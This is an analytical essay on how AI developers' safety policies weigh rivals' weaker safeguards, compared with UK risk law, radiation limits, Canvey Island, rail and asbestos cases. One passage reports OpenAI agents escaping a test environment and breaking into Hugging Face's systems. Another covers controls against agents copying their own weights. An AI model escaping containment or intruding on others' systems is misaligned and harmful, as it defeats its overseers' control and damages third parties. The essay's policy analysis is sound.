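This step is easier when the rival publishes its model's weights. The rival can then no longer monitor or ban users, and AISI says that people with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. But a rival may announce a model before releasing its weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. A developer can be most confident that a rival's safeguards are weak when the rival's model is open-weight, but those models tend to be months behind on capability. A closed model is more likely to be equally capable, but outsiders can see less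 of what its developer does to prevent misuse.

At the third step, the developer must decide how large an increase in total risk would be "meaningful", and which safeguards it could relax, and how far, without causing such an increase. GovAI notes that companies do not explain in their safety frameworks how they carry out any of the three steps. If a company had an 80% chance of being right at each step, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only 51% of the time.

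The errors may also share a cause. GovAI warns that a company may overrate its own safeguards or underrate its competitors', and that commercial pressure could make this worse. Wrongly keeping a safeguard wastes money, but wrongly dropping one may help somebody carry out an attack. This is a reason to let people outside the company check the assessment, especially when the company requested it for financial reasons.

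### Harms that do not depend on switching

GovAI's examples of accidents include bad health advice and harm to users' mental health, and it expects such harms to increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose A has 40 million users and, without a safeguard, its medical answers would seriously injure one user in a million each year. A safeguard that makes the answers ten times safer would reduce injuries from 40 to 4 a year. If B also has 40 million users and no safeguard, its model injures another 40 people a year, but A's safeguard still prevents 36 injuries.

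Switching can matter here if the safeguard is a refusal. If A stops answering medical questions, some users will take them to B, and B's answers may injure them instead. A safeguard that improves A's answers does not drive users away. The developer should therefore consider whether its safeguard would send users to a rival, as well as what kind of harm it prevents.

A company's own AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also cause harm without any misuser. Cybernews reported that OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The switching share does not apply here, because there was no misuser to switch to another company if OpenAI had contained its agents better.

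The value of protecting a model's weights from theft depends partly on whether attackers could switch to another model. They gain little by stealing a model if an equally good one is free to download, but in the months before one is available, theft could give them capabilities they cannot get elsewhere. Switching is irrelevant to controls that stop the company's own agents from copying those weights, because a free alternative does not make an escaped agent less dangerous.

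Many safeguards reduce several of these risks at once, so an ALARP judgment has to add up a safeguard's benefits across all of them. For example, a monitoring system that costs £300 million a year might detect both misuse by customers and dangerous behaviour by the company's own agents. Suppose the finance director is right that every misuser would switch, so that the system's benefit against misuse is zero on the total-risk reading. If the system also prevents £200 million of harm a year by the agents, its cost is 1.5 times its benefit, and with a disproportion factor of 2 the developer must still keep it.

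## How other hazards with many sources are regulated

Regulators of older hazards often have to protect people who are exposed to risks from several companies at once. Radiation is the clearest example because doses from different sources can be added in a single unit.

### Radiation: a ceiling for each source and a limit for each person

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent charity whose advice underlies most national rules on radiation. Its 2007 recommendations define a source as anything that can give people a measurable dose, such as an X-ray machine, a hospital or a nuclear power station. They distinguish a source-related assessment, which covers the dose that one source gives to the people it reaches, from an individual-related assessment, which adds up the doses that one person receives from all the regulated sources.

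The operator of a radiation source must first "optimise" protection, which means keeping the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. This duty is similar to ALARP. In meeting it, the operator must stay within a dose constraint, which limits the dose it may plan for any one person to receive from that source. ICRP introduced constraints because the best scheme for society as a whole can still give a few people much more than the average dose.

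An operator that meets the constraint must still look for reasonable ways to reduce doses further. ICRP declines to name a dose at which the operator may stop looking. The dose limit caps the total dose that one person may receive from all regulated sources in planned operation, apart from medical treatment.

*Radiological protection of people and the environment*, the government's guidance for England, gives two constraints on the radiation dose to any member of the public, measured in millisieverts (mSv). A new source should give no one more than 0.3 mSv a year, counting both its discharges and the radiation that reaches people directly. Discharges from any single site should give no one more than 0.5 mSv a year. Regulators apply both constraints at the planning stage and can make exceptions only when compliance is impracticable. The legal limit for the public is 1 mSv a year, excluding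 natural background radiation, medical exposure and accidents.

Suppose that two old sites, P and Q, discharge waste near a village, and that a third company wants to open site R. The most exposed villager would receive these doses, all of them from discharges:

| Dose in mSv a year | R without a filter | R with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| From P | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| From Q | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| From R | 0.20 | 0.05 |
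| Total | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Total if a fourth site adds 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.95 |

Even without the filter, R satisfies its constraint and the villager's total dose is below the limit. R must still fit the filter if the cost is reasonable, and it cannot refuse on the grounds that the village gets most of its dose from P and Q. If a fourth company then applies to open a site that adds 0.20 mSv, that company also meets its own constraint, but without R's filter the total would exceed the legal limit.

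The example also shows that constraints cannot guarantee that doses stay within the limit. Three sites that each gave a person up to 0.5 mSv could together give that person 1.5 mSv. ICRP responds that one source will generally dominate, so a well-chosen constraint will protect people adequately. Doses near British nuclear sites are currently well below the limit. According to *RIFE 30 Technical Summary, Radioactivity in Food and the Environment, 2024*, the highest public dose near a nuclear site that year was 0.22 mSv, at Capenhurst, followed by 0.20 mSv on the Cumbrian coast near Sellafield. There is less reason to expect one source to dominate in AI, because several companies may offer models of similar capability to the same misusers.

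Radiation regulators never had to choose between the two readings. Each operator reduces the dose from its own source, which seems to favour the own-undertaking reading, but this reduces the total dose by the same amount. R's filter removes 0.15 mSv from the villager's total whatever P and Q do, and Q does not emit more because R emits less. ICRP treats sources separately because the effect of one does not depend on the others, as long as doses are well below the level that directly damages tissue. The benefit of R's filter would therefore be the same under both readings, as it was for the mine owner's measures in *Edwards*.

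Natural sources give the public by far the largest part of its radiation exposure, but the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) says this is no reason to pay less attention to smaller man-made sources that are easier to control. An AI developer that points to the size of the risk from its rivals makes much the same argument that ICRP rejects. The analogy is imperfect because the risk from rivals might increase when a developer reduces its own, whereas natural radiation does not increase when an operator reduces the exposure it causes.

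ICRP also warns against artificially splitting a source to avoid protective action, or lumping sources together to exaggerate the need for it. An AI regulator would face the first problem if a company released one model under several names, each with its own allowance. A ceiling for each company would prevent this, much as England's whole-site constraint stops an operator from adding sources indefinitely.

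Responsibility is also clearly divided. The operator is responsible for its own source, the government decides which uses of radiation are justified, and the regulator checks the combined dose before it grants a permit. ICRP acknowledges that it is rarely possible to assess someone's total exposure precisely, so the regulator relies on approximations. But it knows where the sites are, can measure what they discharge and can refuse permits for new ones. An AI regulator would have no instrument for measuring how many people try to misuse each model and would have to estimate it, including for models that foreign companies have published for anyone to download.

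The public limit of 1 mSv applies to normal operation. For exposures that may never happen, ICRP uses a risk constraint, which restricts the risk, rather than the dose, from one source. A risk constraint is closer than a dose limit to what an AI regulator would need for a rare attack or an escaped agent.

### Canvey Island: one estimate for all the plants together

In the 1970s Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, had about 33,000 residents, a British Gas methane terminal and two large tank farms. Oil refineries and other chemical works stood nearby on the mainland, and two companies had permission to build new refineries on the island. The local MP, Sir Bernard Braine, once held up the House of Commons overnight to describe the danger. A public inquiry followed, and one of its assessors suggested a study of the "totality of risks", including the chance that a fire or explosion at one plant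 would set off another.

HSE gave the work to the Safety and Reliability Directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Hansard (1978) records that the investigators visited each installation, identified possible accidents, and estimated how likely each was and how many people it would hurt. They also covered ships, pipelines, roads and railways. They then calculated the risk for particular districts, including five on the island. HSE had asked them to err on the side of pessimism. The report noted that none of the companies had systematically examined the few serious accidents that could harm the surrounding community.

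An article by Dunster, HSE's deputy director general, in *Un organisme réglementaire face au concept de risque* gives the main results. He thought the pessimism probably did not exaggerate the probabilities or casualty numbers more than tenfold.

| Chances in a million each year | Before improvements | After improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a person living nearby, existing plants | 530 | 130 |
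| The same, with the proposed plants | 920 | 140 |
| Accident killing more than 1,500, existing plants | 1,700 | 300 |
| The same, with the proposed plants | 2,910 | 400 |

HSE concluded that no plant needed to close if the companies made the recommended improvements, and that it had no safety objection to the new plants. The employment secretary, Albert Booth, said that after the improvements Canvey would be safer than at the time of the report, even with all the new developments, according to Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock* (1979). The figures in the table support his claim, since 140 is far below 530. Braine called it "a lunatic conclusion" to tell people that their danger could be cut by half or more and then add two new hazards.

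Braine had a point about the baseline, because the companies could improve the existing plants whether or not anybody built a refinery. The fair comparison is therefore between the two figures in the right-hand column. By that comparison, the proposed plants added only 10 chances in a million to an individual's risk of death, but they raised the chance of an accident killing more than 1,500 people by a third, from 300 to 400 in a million. An AI developer could make the same mistake by setting the combined benefits of everybody's new safeguards against the danger of its own new model.

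Braine told the Commons that, according to the report, British Gas's activities accounted for about a third of the risk from the existing installations and would account for about the same proportion after the improvements. If the total fell by roughly three quarters, British Gas had to reduce its own part by about as much, even though the others combined accounted for more of the risk.

HSE then asked each operator for specific changes to its own equipment. British Gas was to empty a pipeline of liquefied petroleum gas, and it expected to cut its stock of that gas from more than 12,000 tons to about 3,000 by April 1979. Texaco and London and Coastal Oil Wharves were to increase the capacity of the walls around their tanks. Fisons was monitoring the purity of its ammonia, because impurities could endanger the storage sphere. The Port of London Authority had to enforce an eight-knot speed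 limit in the estuary. The proposed refineries would need further measures, such as a water spray in one unit and a new gas pipeline.

HSE believed it could impose all the suggestions under the general duties of the 1974 Act if necessary. A firm could choose another method only if it achieved an equal standard of safety. So the combined estimate helped the government decide whether plants should close and whether new ones could open, while each firm was responsible for the hazards on its own site. Neither minister's account suggests that HSE asked less of a firm because its neighbours were dangerous.

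Critics attacked both the method and the size of the estimates. HSE commissioned a second report, published in 1981, which revised the method and found rather lower risks, according to GlobalSpec's *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. A later HSE document, available from ONR, cites the second report for a chance of about 1 in 5,000 a year, after improvements, of an accident causing at least 1,500 deaths or serious injuries. HSE called even this figure conservative. By October 1981, HSE had served three enforcement notices on one of the high-risk installations and begun one prosecution, according to Hansard (1981).

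Canvey resembles the AI case because several companies endangered the same people and none of them could have worked out the combined risk alone. HSE could work it out because it had the power to inspect every plant in the area and the plants stayed where they were. Most of the measures also worked regardless of what the neighbouring plants did, and a stronger wall around Texaco's tanks did not push burning oil towards another company's tanks.

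The reduction in British Gas's stock is a partial exception. Booth reported that the company had already shipped about 6,000 tons elsewhere, and he counted this as an improvement at Canvey without mentioning the risk at the destination. The own-undertaking reading would treat misusers who leave for a rival the same way. But Booth was answering a question about Canvey, and gas, unlike a misuser who changes models, can go to a place where it endangers fewer people.

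### When an accident at one site can spread to the next

Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, regulators must identify groups of sites where being close together could make a major accident more likely or more severe, which is known as the domino effect. Operators in a group must exchange the information they need to account for the overall hazard in their safety policies, safety reports and emergency plans. Each operator also keeps its own duty to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents.

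Here the marginal risks add up to more than the total, the reverse of what happens when misusers can switch. Suppose that plant X has one chance in 1,000 each year of an explosion that kills ten people, and that the blast would also burst a tank at plant Y and kill another 100. The expected toll is 0.11 deaths a year. Removing X would prevent all of it, and removing Y would prevent 0.10. These marginal risks add up to 0.21, almost twice the total, because most of the harm requires both plants and is therefore counted twice.

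Similarly, when an attacker combines two companies' models, neither developer sees the whole plan. A duty to exchange information could help them recognise it, as it helps neighbouring plants, but somebody would first have to decide which developers belong in the group. Regulators of chemical sites can do this with a map and a list of the substances each site stores. An attacker can combine any two models that are available over the internet, so a group of AI developers would have no natural boundary.

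### Train passengers who move to the roads

Railways offer a closer parallel to switching. Travelling by train is much safer than travelling the same distance by car, so a safety measure that makes trains slower or more expensive can increase road deaths by leading passengers to drive instead. After a derailment killed four people at Hatfield in October 2000, Railtrack, which then owned the tracks, imposed more than a thousand speed restrictions. The restrictions caused severe delays, and many passengers found another way to travel.

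Suppose a new braking system would prevent two deaths a year on a railway, but paying for it would raise fares, and the passengers who switched to driving would add three road deaths a year. On the own-undertaking reading, the benefit is two lives saved a year, but on the total-risk reading, the system costs money and causes a net loss of one life a year, so no disproportion factor could make it compulsory.

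The Office of Rail and Road, the railway regulator, enforces the 1974 Act on the railways, so train operators have the same section 3 duty as other employers. *Taking Safe Decisions*, guidance from the industry's Rail Safety and Standards Board, separates the measures a company must take by law from those it takes for commercial reasons. Higher fares can lead some passengers to drive instead, and so add to road deaths. A collision between two cars is hard to describe as a risk from the conduct of a railway, which suggests that these deaths do not belong in the operator's judgment of what the law requires. A company could argue that they do, because its own fares put those drivers on the road.

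The government does count these road deaths when it decides how to spend public money. The Department for Transport's appraisal guidance includes the change in road accidents when a scheme moves people between cars and trains. The government could also keep passengers from switching to cars by paying for the braking system out of taxation, so that fares stay the same. This would save the two lives without losing the three.

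An AI developer has no such partner at present. It cannot stop a rival from serving the people it turns away, and a national government may not be able to either if the rival is abroad. The cases also differ morally, because passengers who decide to drive, like the swimmers on Hampstead Heath, accept much of the extra danger themselves, and misusers do not.

### GAMAB: at least as good as what exists

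France has an alternative to ALARP for railways called GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). It requires a new transport system to be at least as safe as an equivalent system already in service. The European railway standard EN 50126 lists both GAMAB and ALARP among several ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Because GAMAB applies to overall safety, designers can accept more of one danger if they reduce other dangers enough to compensate. For example, a driverless metro may introduce new kinds of software failure if it removes at least as much risk from drivers' mistakes.

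GAMAB gives little support to a developer who wants to match a rival's weaker safeguards, although it too compares a product with what other people already run. It requires a new system to be at least as safe as one whose safety people have already accepted. A developer who drops a filter after a rival's release is making an existing product less safe, and has chosen that rival for comparison because its safeguards are weak.

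Suppose that misusers succeed in 1% of their attempts with a rival's model and 0.2% with the developer's current model, and that the developer plans a new model with a 0.9% success rate. The new model would pass a comparison with the rival's, but its success rate would be more than four times the limit set by the developer's current model. Under GAMAB, a railway engineer would have to justify the choice of reference system, and a line that nobody had ever approved would be hard to justify.

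One weakness of GAMAB is that, unlike ALARP, it does not require an improvement just because the improvement is cheap. It also puts no ceiling on total risk, because ten new rail lines that are each as safe as the old one will together have more accidents than it did. For AI, even a strict version that always used the safest existing model as its reference would need something like the radiation dose limit to control the models' combined risk.

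### Asbestos and several employers

While the regimes described so far try to prevent harm, asbestos law has had to decide what each contributor owes once harm has happened. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears decades after exposure. A worker may have breathed in fibres at several employers' premises, and doctors cannot tell which exposure was responsible. Under the ordinary rule, a claimant must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's negligence. A worker with several negligent employers often could not prove this against any of them, and so would get nothing.

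In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords made an exception, allowing such a claimant to succeed by showing that the employer's breach of duty had materially increased the risk of the disease. An employer could no longer avoid liability by arguing that another employer might have caused the disease. Nobody in the case argued that liability should be divided, so each employer found liable owed the full amount.

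Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the Lords considered how to divide liability between employers. Mr Barker had been exposed to asbestos while working for two employers and while self-employed. The Lords decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to its contribution to the risk, which a court might judge from how long and how heavily it had exposed the worker. If one employer had gone out of business without insurance, the victim would lose that employer's share of the compensation.

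Parliament reversed this within months. Section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 makes each responsible employer liable for the whole of the damage in mesothelioma cases. An employer that has paid can seek contributions from the others. Suppose three employers exposed a worker equally, the damages are £300,000, and one employer is insolvent and uninsured. Under *Barker*, the worker's family would get £100,000 from each of the other two and lose the rest. Under the Act, the family can claim the full £300,000 from either solvent employer, and those two employers have to divide the £100,000 shortfall between them.

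The division of liability in *Barker* is close to the Shapley share, whereas under the Act, compensating the victim comes first and liability is divided later. Under either rule, an employer cannot escape liability by showing that the other exposures might have been enough to cause the disease. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the Supreme Court applied the exception to a factory that had raised a worker's risk by only 18% above her risk from asbestos in the general atmosphere.

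These decisions are nevertheless an imperfect guide to the dispute between the engineers and the finance director. Every employer in *Fairchild* had exposed the worker, but nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease. If an attacker uses only A's model, A's records may clearly show this, and B has contributed nothing to the attack. A would argue in its defence that the attacker could have used B's model instead, which is a claim about something that did not happen. A closer parallel to *Fairchild* is an attacker who consults both models when nobody can establish which model's answer enabled the attack.

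The asbestos rules also determine who pays compensation after harm occurs, whereas ALARP governs which precautions a company must take beforehand. Parliament confined section 3 of the 2006 Act to mesothelioma, so it is not a general rule for harms with several contributors. Victims of an AI-assisted attack would have to persuade a court to extend the *Fairchild* exception, or persuade Parliament to legislate again.

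## Which quantity AI company policies and AI laws use

HSE could work out Canvey Island's combined risk because it could inspect every plant there. Frontier AI developers work in several countries and no single regulator can inspect them all, so the companies have largely decided for themselves how much a rival's conduct should change their own safeguards. They state their positions in voluntary safety frameworks, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has changed its position twice.

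### Anthropic from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy set out capability levels and the safeguards needed at each to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

In this first version, other developers mattered only under an exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, that was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. If AI could help stop that actor, Anthropic might substantially loosen its own restrictions. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

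Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions because its AI was useful for defence, which differs from the finance director's argument that safeguards have become pointless. A commercial rival with a poor filter would not have been grounds for loosening the restrictions.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, came much closer to the finance director's position. In a footnote that it kept in versions 2.1 and 2.2, Anthropic said it might lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk. Its reason was that the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would then be small. If it did lower its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

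The extra risk in that footnote is marginal risk measured against rivals' models. In the example with 60 flexible attackers, B's arrival cuts A's marginal risk from 0.72 expected attacks a year to 0.18. Anthropic did not say how small the extra risk had to be, or set a minimum level for its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summed up the company's commitment as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This rule was about the risk from Anthropic's models, so it fit awkwardly with the footnote's exception, which depended on how much they added to the risk from everyone else. Holden Karnofsky (2026) defended the next version in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He conceded that readers could easily have taken the earlier policy for a binding promise,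 but pointed out that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy moved the argument about competitors from a footnote to the introduction. The current wording is in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic explains there that its previous policy aimed to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. It now says that from society's perspective "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", which is total risk.

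Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic says that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Its old footnote gave a different reason, which was that a safeguard is less valuable when a rival has none. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

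### What Anthropic still promises to do alone

In Version 3, Anthropic separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to carry out its plans regardless of what any other company does, but says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's own plans would cover the filter in the dispute between the engineers and the finance director. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it introduced. Classifiers are automatic filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The details may change, but only if the new measures are equally or more robust. If a finance director at Anthropic wanted to remove the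 pathogen filter because of a rival's release, the company would have to depart from this plan or change the policy.

The two lists differ much more for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system show that no user, even one backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. It thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports on the results. A company could complete all of these substantial projects and still be unable to show that it meets the recommended standard.

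The company can also change the unconditional plans by amending its policy, whereas an employer cannot amend section 3 of the 1974 Act. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, can propose changes. The Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it.

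### What happens when Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Every few months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. In each report, it must analyse the "absolute risk" from each type of threat, meaning the risk that remains after its safeguards, and say whether the benefits justify the risks. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk that other developers' systems already pose.

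Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. This definition is looser than the difference between total risk with A and total risk without A. A company could satisfy it by calculating that A adds 0.18 attacks, or by stating that its model is one of several dangerous ones.

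The result depends heavily on how a developer interprets "unavoidably". In the example with two interchangeable models, each developer concludes that its own safeguard would prevent no attacks if it treats the other's open model as unavoidable, but the two safeguards together would prevent 0.90 attacks a year.

Extra rules apply if Anthropic decides that the industry as a whole is imposing a high absolute level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly with a marginal risk analysis. It must then also disclose four things:

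- what it knows about how its current and future models, and their safeguards, compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk;
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including for its safety research and policy work;
- what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and to encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the Board and the Trust. But when marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

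The duty to disclose has a lower threshold than the duty to get approval, since an argument can play some part in a decision without playing a major one. Neither duty applies just because a rival's model affected the reasoning. If Anthropic judged that industry-wide risk was moderate, it could cite rivals without making the four disclosures. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the risk is high and how much the argument mattered, whereas a defendant under section 40 would have to satisfy a court.

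Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows that a developer can describe marginal risk without relying on it to argue that risk is low. The report covers both the absolute risk and the marginal risk given that other developers exist, which the blogger Zvi welcomed in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But its chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, bases its case on eight claims, none of which concerns a competitor. They include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. If these claims hold, the risk is low regardless of what other developers have released.

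Anthropic had nevertheless raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company has little need for an argument about marginal risk while it can honestly call its absolute risk low, but it will be tempted to use one when it no longer can.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

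Appendix A of version 3.4, by contrast, commits Anthropic to do more in certain competitive situations. In this appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that passes Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
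| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or soon to have them, can make strong arguments of that kind | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

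The first two rows fit the total-risk reading well. In the example with 60 flexible attackers, A's safeguard averts 0.72 attacks when A has no rival or when B already has a safeguard, but only 0.18 when B is on the market without one. In that last case, neither row's rule would require a delay.

One careless competitor could therefore be enough to release Anthropic from both commitments to delay. If three companies are about to build highly capable models and one of them cannot make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic neither has a clear lead nor faces only careful rivals. It says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and explained in April 2026 that it had always been free to do so. But it would not break its policy by choosing not to pause in those cases.

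These rules became less hypothetical on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had stated that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

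Both statements can be true, because the policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling in the rate of AI progress as well as one it has already observed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the private version of the August Risk Report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just under the policy's threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

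According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times then reported, just before the listing, that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The report presumably refers to the same threshold.

Meeting the threshold makes Anthropic's plans for automated research relevant. It may also make Appendix A relevant, because the first row covers a developer that is *about to* have a highly capable model. But this doesn't mean that Anthropic has relied on a marginal risk analysis. Zinner notes that the prospectus does not identify the future models or give a date for them. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications, and on 12 November the latest dated entry on its policy page was still the August Risk Report. If Anthropic admits in its next report that industry-wide risk is high and points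 to competitors, the four disclosures will show how it uses the argument in practice.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework. Section 4.3 of version 2, from April 2025, deals with a rival that releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, the two levels at which OpenAI requires safeguards, without protections comparable to OpenAI's own. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If it can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on three conditions:

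- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The first condition uses total risk. Suppose A has a safeguard that stops all its misusers, B has none, and 60 of the 100 attackers are flexible. Total risk is 0.82. If A drops the safeguard, total risk rises to 1.00, a 22% increase. OpenAI does not say whether that would be "meaningful". If all 100 attackers are flexible, total risk is 1.00 with or without A's safeguard, so dropping it easily meets the first condition.

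It would still fail the third condition. A has to stay more protective than B even when every attacker can switch to B, although on the total-risk reading A's remaining safeguard then prevents no attacks. OpenAI's stated reason is to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. The condition has no value in a calculation that holds other companies' behaviour fixed, because it protects against what those companies may do next.

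Suppose developer A's safeguards stop 90% of misuse and developer B's stop 50%. Under OpenAI's third condition, A could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 51%. The decline would end there, because A's safeguards would still be better than B's and B could not cite them to justify weakening its own. Under the footnote in Anthropic's version 2, A could in principle have gone below 50%. If B's policy had the same footnote, B could then have weakened its safeguards in response.

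The third condition is only as reliable as the comparison it depends on. A company that refuses fewer requests than another but bans more accounts may sincerely believe that it is still more protective.

### Rivals in the definition of danger

Anthropic and OpenAI first define a dangerous capability and then set out what happens if a rival has it too. For some other developers, the existence of a similar rival model can influence whether their own model counts as dangerous.

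The table describes four company policies published in February 2025: Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, and the second version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind published a third version in September 2025.

| Developer | How other tools or developers enter | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
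| Google DeepMind | Some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole field applies them, so its adoption of them may depend on others | Other developers' current practice |
| Meta | At the highest risk level, the model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario that people cannot carry out with existing tools and resources | Existing tools |
| Microsoft | The assessment considers the model's uplift beyond currently available tools and information, including open-weight models | Today's tools, with open-weight models named |
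| Amazon | A critical capability must give material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools | Publicly available research and tools |

Google DeepMind is the closest of the four to Anthropic's third version. It describes the safety of frontier AI as a global public good and presents some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society effectively only if all the relevant organisations applied them. It therefore considers total risk when reasoning about these safeguards.

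Meta undertakes to stop development if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. On a literal reading, if a rival's model already enabled the scenario, no later model could do so uniquely, just as none of the ten people who could have released a copy of GPT-2 would have made a difference to the outcome. Meta also has a second level for models that give significant uplift without enabling a whole scenario. It would not release these, so a model that did not uniquely enable a scenario could still be withheld. But much would depend on whether Meta counted rival models among "existing tools".

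Amazon's wording leaves a similar doubt. A free model that anyone can download is surely a publicly available tool, but a model that a rival sells to the public, with filters the rival may later tighten, is a less obvious case.

Microsoft explicitly names open-weight models, which removes the doubt about them. These models tend to lag months behind the frontier, so a new frontier model would usually still show some uplift over them on the day of its release. That uplift could disappear later without any change to the model. Microsoft lists this comparison as one consideration in a broader assessment, so it need not decide the outcome.

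Counting rivals' models in the threshold can also reduce what the public learns. Under OpenAI's rule, a developer that relaxes a safeguard after a rival's release has to announce it. A developer that decides its model gives no material uplift over what already exists may never have required the safeguard, so it has no change to announce. The same reasoning about rivals can then remain in a capability assessment that few outsiders will read.

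### Two baselines in one policy

A company can use one baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and another to decide whether its safeguards matter. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI measures a model's biological and chemical help to a novice against the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT had not been released then, so a novice had the internet but no capable chatbot. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 also uses the 2021 baseline. When OpenAI decides whether safeguards matter, in section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, it considers what rivals have released now.

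Anthropic does something similar. It asks whether a model could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop novel chemical and biological weapons. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic's provisions on marginal risk and competitors refer to current and forthcoming rivals.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research uses yet another baseline, the rate at which AI would progress without significant help from AI. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better algorithms, a year at the threshold's doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain, the same as two normal years. Anthropic has to estimate this baseline because AI already assists research, so progress without that help can no longer be observed.

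The risk a model adds can differ greatly depending on whether the baseline is a fixed date or the models rivals offer now. Suppose that misusers with the best 2023 models would have succeeded 0.15% of the time, compared with 0.1% with no model. If A is the only modern model, its 80 users raise the expected number of attacks by 80 × (0.01 − 0.0015) = 0.68 a year over the 2023 baseline. Compared with today's market, which already includes B, A adds 0.18 a year, or nothing if everybody can use B.

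The first figure can bring the safeguard into force and the second can then remove it. The two are consistent because they measure different things. The first, which uses a fixed baseline, shows whether the technology has become dangerous, and that does not change just because dangerous models become common. The second uses a moving baseline and shows whether one company's restraint still makes a difference. A reader who saw only one of the figures could easily mistake it for the other.

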